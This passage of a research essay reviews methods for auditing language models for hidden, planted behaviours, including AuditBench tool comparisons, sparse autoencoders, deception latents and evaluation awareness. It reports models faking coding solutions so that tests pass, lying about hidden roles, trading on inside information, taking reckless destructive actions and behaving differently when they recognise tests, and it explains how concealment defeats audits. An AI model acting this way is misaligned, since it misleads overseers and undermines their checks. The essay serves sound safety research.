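The success of the best prompting tool, text completion with generated prompts, also depended on how the models were trained. It found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two groups that learned from documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have found only about 31% in the models that learned from conversations. A model that learned its behaviour from documents may reproduce similar documents when it continues raw text, so the tool's large lead is partly due to how the researchers planted the behaviours. In the hardest group, which learned from conversations and was penalised for confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

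The autoencoder did clearly help the agent audit one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 with the autoencoder, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded more often with the activation oracle (14 runs) and with two of the prompting tools (15 runs each).

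None of the internal tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle all read activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts mentioned Anthropic, the components behind the favouritism may never have been active, which could explain the failure. User sampling worked well. The model wrote messages in the voice of users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies.

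### Evidence that the agent did not use

Before running the full trials, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never tried basic text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway. Generating the prompts automatically solved much of this problem, which is why the same technique could score 35% in one version and more than 50% in another.

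A tool could also lead the agent away from a good investigation. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults. When the agent received summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with plain chat, and overall success fell to 30.9%. The summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. The agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but strong concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

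In other cases the agent saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model handled impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results and presenting it as a full solution. Its active latents included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code but never checked for faked solutions. Someone who already knows the hidden behaviour can easily see that this latent is relevant, but an auditor has to think of the behaviour first.

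### Why the internal tools did so little

AuditBench did not measure how widely the computation behind each hidden behaviour was spread across components, so it can't show whether the internal tools struggled because that computation was too spread out. The method of planting the behaviour, the design of the tools and the ability of the investigator could all have produced similar results.

There is strong evidence that the way a behaviour is planted affects how well auditing tools find it. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the success of internal tools still varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to another. Activation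 oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of tests on models trained directly, and in 16.3% of tests on models that learned it from the answers of another model that already had it. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

The strongest results in that study generally came from comparing a model's activations with those of the model it was trained from. An auditor of a real model may have no suitable earlier version to compare it with, or the two versions may differ in thousands of ways unrelated to the hidden behaviour.

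Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in models that answer medical questions. An AI auditor then investigated 163 of them. Honesty steering, a sparse autoencoder and a relative of the logit lens all helped the auditor find the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered its score for the age bias by 0.21 on a scale of 1 to 5. The auditor's success with prompting alone had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Some of the variation between biases therefore comes from how openly the models expressed them, which has little to do with the number of components involved.

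Planted behaviours may also make internal tools look better than they are. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied odd behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30. The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent predicted either from the transcript alone or with an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a third tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved the predictions.

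That result is unlikely to be due to a weak investigator. It held for agents built on models from three companies, and the researchers also had a strong model spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. The tools' outputs usually described both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but the descriptions in ordinary language stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The tools made information readable without showing how the model used it. The result doesn't apply to causal tools, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching, which could have let an agent come close to running the experiment itself.

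The investigator can still matter in other settings. *AuditBench* used a small model as its investigator, and *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that automated auditors' results can depend on the context they receive.

Better tool design can help too, at least with planted behaviours. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, first trained a sparse autoencoder on four reference models together. They then used its latents, *z*, to reconstruct the activation *h* of the model under audit as closely as possible, and trained a second autoencoder on the remainder,

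*r* = *h* − *Dz*,

where *D* is a matrix fitted to the audited model. The remainder should contain whatever the reference models don't share. The researchers planted odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in two models. The planted objective was the top-ranked latent in all six runs, three for each model. On the one model where the researchers also tried an ordinary autoencoder and a method that compares two models, both failed to do this.

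Wu and Che also tested causation by intervening while the models ran. This reduced the planted behaviour to zero for all three objectives in both models and left matched controls unaffected. Each hidden objective could therefore be controlled through a small, identifiable part of the model's computation. But a little extra training on one peculiar subject may leave an unusually distinct trace, and a dangerous objective that developed gradually might have much more in common with the reference models.

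None of these studies varied how widely a behaviour was spread through the network while keeping everything else the same. Gradient routing could make such an experiment possible. Researchers could confine a behaviour to reserved neurons in one model, let it spread freely in another, match how often the two models show it, and compare how easily auditors find it in each. There is good evidence that the training method, the tool and how an investigator uses it all affect the results, but the effect of distributed computation is still unknown.

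### Deception latents during a lie

An auditor could also skip the open-ended search and watch only the latents already labelled as deception. *The Secret Agenda* tested this with a party game about hidden roles. Each model received a transcript of earlier rounds, in which it secretly led one side. The other players then demanded to know its side. The rules forbade lying, but the model could expect a pardon for lying, and telling the truth would probably make it lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, in 2 to 30 trials per model.

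The researchers examined some of these lies with ready-made autoencoders whose latents had automatically generated labels. In a Gemma model, a latent for secrecy was reliably active, but latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down, and the model continued to lie about its side. Adjusting a latent for bananas in the same way could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool could control at least some topics.

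A latent labelled from stories about betrayal may not respond to a short false statement about which team a player is on. Something in the model may still control the lie, despite the failure of the labelled latents. The relevant latents might have had other labels, or the signal might have been spread over so many latents that changing one made no difference. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary. The findings are a good reason to distrust labels, but they provide little evidence about whether the model has a mechanism for deception.

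A second experiment in the same study ignored the labels. The researchers gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. Patterns of activity across many latents separated the cases where it made the trade from those where it refused. But the latents that differed most had labels such as securities regulation, financial transactions and quantity fields in structured data. The separation may therefore reflect how much the text was about placing a trade rather than a decision to break the law.

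### Internal evidence in Anthropic's safety reports

Developers have begun to include evidence from inside the model in their reports on new models. The examples here come from Anthropic, which Seth and Sankarapu describe as an exception to the largest laboratories' retreat from ambitious interpretability research.

According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Anthropic then used gradients to identify latents that seemed to affect the model's behaviour. The labels of these latents included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

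Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion in its report on a later model, Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company wrote that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. If latents for wrongdoing were active during such actions, that would be evidence that the model represented the actions as wrong. To show that this representation affected the model's behaviour, researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the model became more or less reckless. A latent's label alone can't establish either point, as the inactive deception latents show.

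*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic scored internal evidence for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated behavioural tests, and a judge rated the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected some state of the model to a concrete choice it made. For awareness of being tested, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

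cheema objects that the report gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the tests make it look safer than it is. Researchers could suppress the model's representation of being tested and repeat the tests, although honesty steering in *AuditBench* shows that an intervention can create misleading behaviour of its own.

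Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does not rely on internal evidence alone to conclude that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment in its models is very unlikely. It gives several separate grounds, including experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and tests of the models themselves. The listed limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

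Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had linked its assessment to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. So the company became less confident because of the models' behaviour rather than anything it found by inspecting their components.

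### What finding a component supports

A component-level audit gives its best evidence when it finds something. Suppose an auditor reports that a latent makes a model promote a certain brand of dessert. The auditor can support this claim with five checks:

- Changing the latent should change how often the model promotes the brand, and by much more than changing random latents of similar activity does. If the auditor ablates the latent, its activity should go to a neutral value, which isn't always zero.
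- The same change should leave other behaviours intact, including close relatives such as recommending restaurants or writing an advertisement on request.
- The effect should recur in situations that the auditor didn't use to find the latent, with other users, other subjects and longer conversations.
- The auditor should repeat the search with the latent switched off, in case other components produce the same behaviour or take over when it is gone.
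- The report should state which layers and situations the search covered, and how much of the activations the autoencoder left unexplained.

A latent that passes only the test of causal effect is still worth reporting, because it shows that the model contains something that can produce the behaviour. The auditor shouldn't call it a latent for promoting the brand unless it also passes the test of specificity. If the search for backups finds other components, removing this latent alone won't make the model safe.

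*AuditBench* doesn't show how often auditors report behaviours a model doesn't have, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent always had ten guesses. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to include models with no planted behaviour and allow the agent to report that it found nothing.

### What finding nothing supports

If an audit finds nothing, the model may have no hidden behaviour, or the audit may have missed it. How much confidence the auditor should gain depends on how often the same audit would find a behaviour that was really there. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and let *s* be the audit's success rate on such models. If there are no false alarms, the chance that a model with a clean result still has a hidden behaviour is

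0.1(1 − *s*) / [0.1(1 − *s*) + 0.9].

| Success rate taken from *AuditBench* | Remaining chance of a hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| 86.6% (best tool, easiest group) | 1.5% |
| 58.0% (best tool, all models) | 4.5% |
| 22.2% (average of all tools, hardest group) | 8.0% |

A clean result from the best tool on the easiest models would be fairly reassuring. On the hardest models, a clean result from a typical audit would lower the probability of a hidden behaviour only from 10% to 8%. An auditor of a real model doesn't know which group the model most resembles. Repeating the same audit may not help much, because some behaviours are consistently hard to find. With plain chat, for example, the agent found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but the excessive deference in only 17.

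An auditor could estimate *s* by planting a range of behaviours in copies of the model under audit and counting how many the audit finds. The results of Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the auditor should plant each behaviour by several methods. The estimate might still be too high if behaviours that arise naturally are harder to find than planted ones.

An auditor who searches a model's components can miss something in additional ways. A search that ranks components one at a time can discard some that the behaviour depends on, like *S* and *C* in the circuit behind the mouse's warning. A component may also be inactive on every prompt the auditor tries, or lie in the part of the activations that an autoencoder leaves unexplained. So if the auditor finds no deception components, they can conclude only that this search didn't detect any in the situations tested.

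### The case for internal audits

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during every test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Better prompts may make concealment harder, but evaluators still can't tell the two apart from a clean record. They also argue that laws and standards increasingly call for evidence that such objectives are absent, while independent evaluators usually have access only to a model's outputs. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on demographic bias.

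Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The developer would support the claim with a probe, an activation-patching experiment that identifies components the refusals depend on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three in a secure computing environment, to keep the model's weights secret, and publish the outcome even if the results didn't hold up. The probe would need an AUC of at least 0.95, and removing the components would have to change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. They think that probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full tests of the largest models are not.

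They acknowledge that internal evidence could give false reassurance, since a probe can give reproducible results without measuring anything that matters for safety. They therefore require different kinds of evidence to agree. This helps less if the methods share a flaw. For example, if the developer chose both the probe and the components using prompts that differ in both harmfulness and refusal, both could track harmfulness rather than refusal and still agree.

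The proposed threshold also relies on early results for deception probes, which performed much worse on other tests. The trial would check for something the model reliably does in a stated context, so it would be a good way to confirm that a safeguard is present. But it wouldn't rule out a hidden objective, the problem that motivates the proposal.

### The case for behaviour and probes

In the trials so far, prompting was usually the better use of an auditor's effort. The three best tools in *AuditBench* used prompting, which needs no access to a model's weights. Its evidence is also easier to interpret, because an auditor who suspects that a detail of the prompt causes a behaviour can change that detail and run the model again, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the parameter names.

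Probes can detect hidden behaviour in some cases where text cannot, such as the Bird Labs denials in *Telling FIBS*. But the probe in that paper gave almost no signal when the same model dealt with free customers, so a weak signal, like an empty list of components, does not prove that a behaviour is absent.

Internal tools were most useful in *AuditBench* when the agent treated their output as a lead. With the model that opposed AI regulation, the agent picked out a subject from the latents and asked about it until the bias appeared in the answers. This works only if the right question can elicit the behaviour. If a model concealed its objective from every questioner, auditors would have to detect it from internal evidence alone, and none of these trials tested whether they can.
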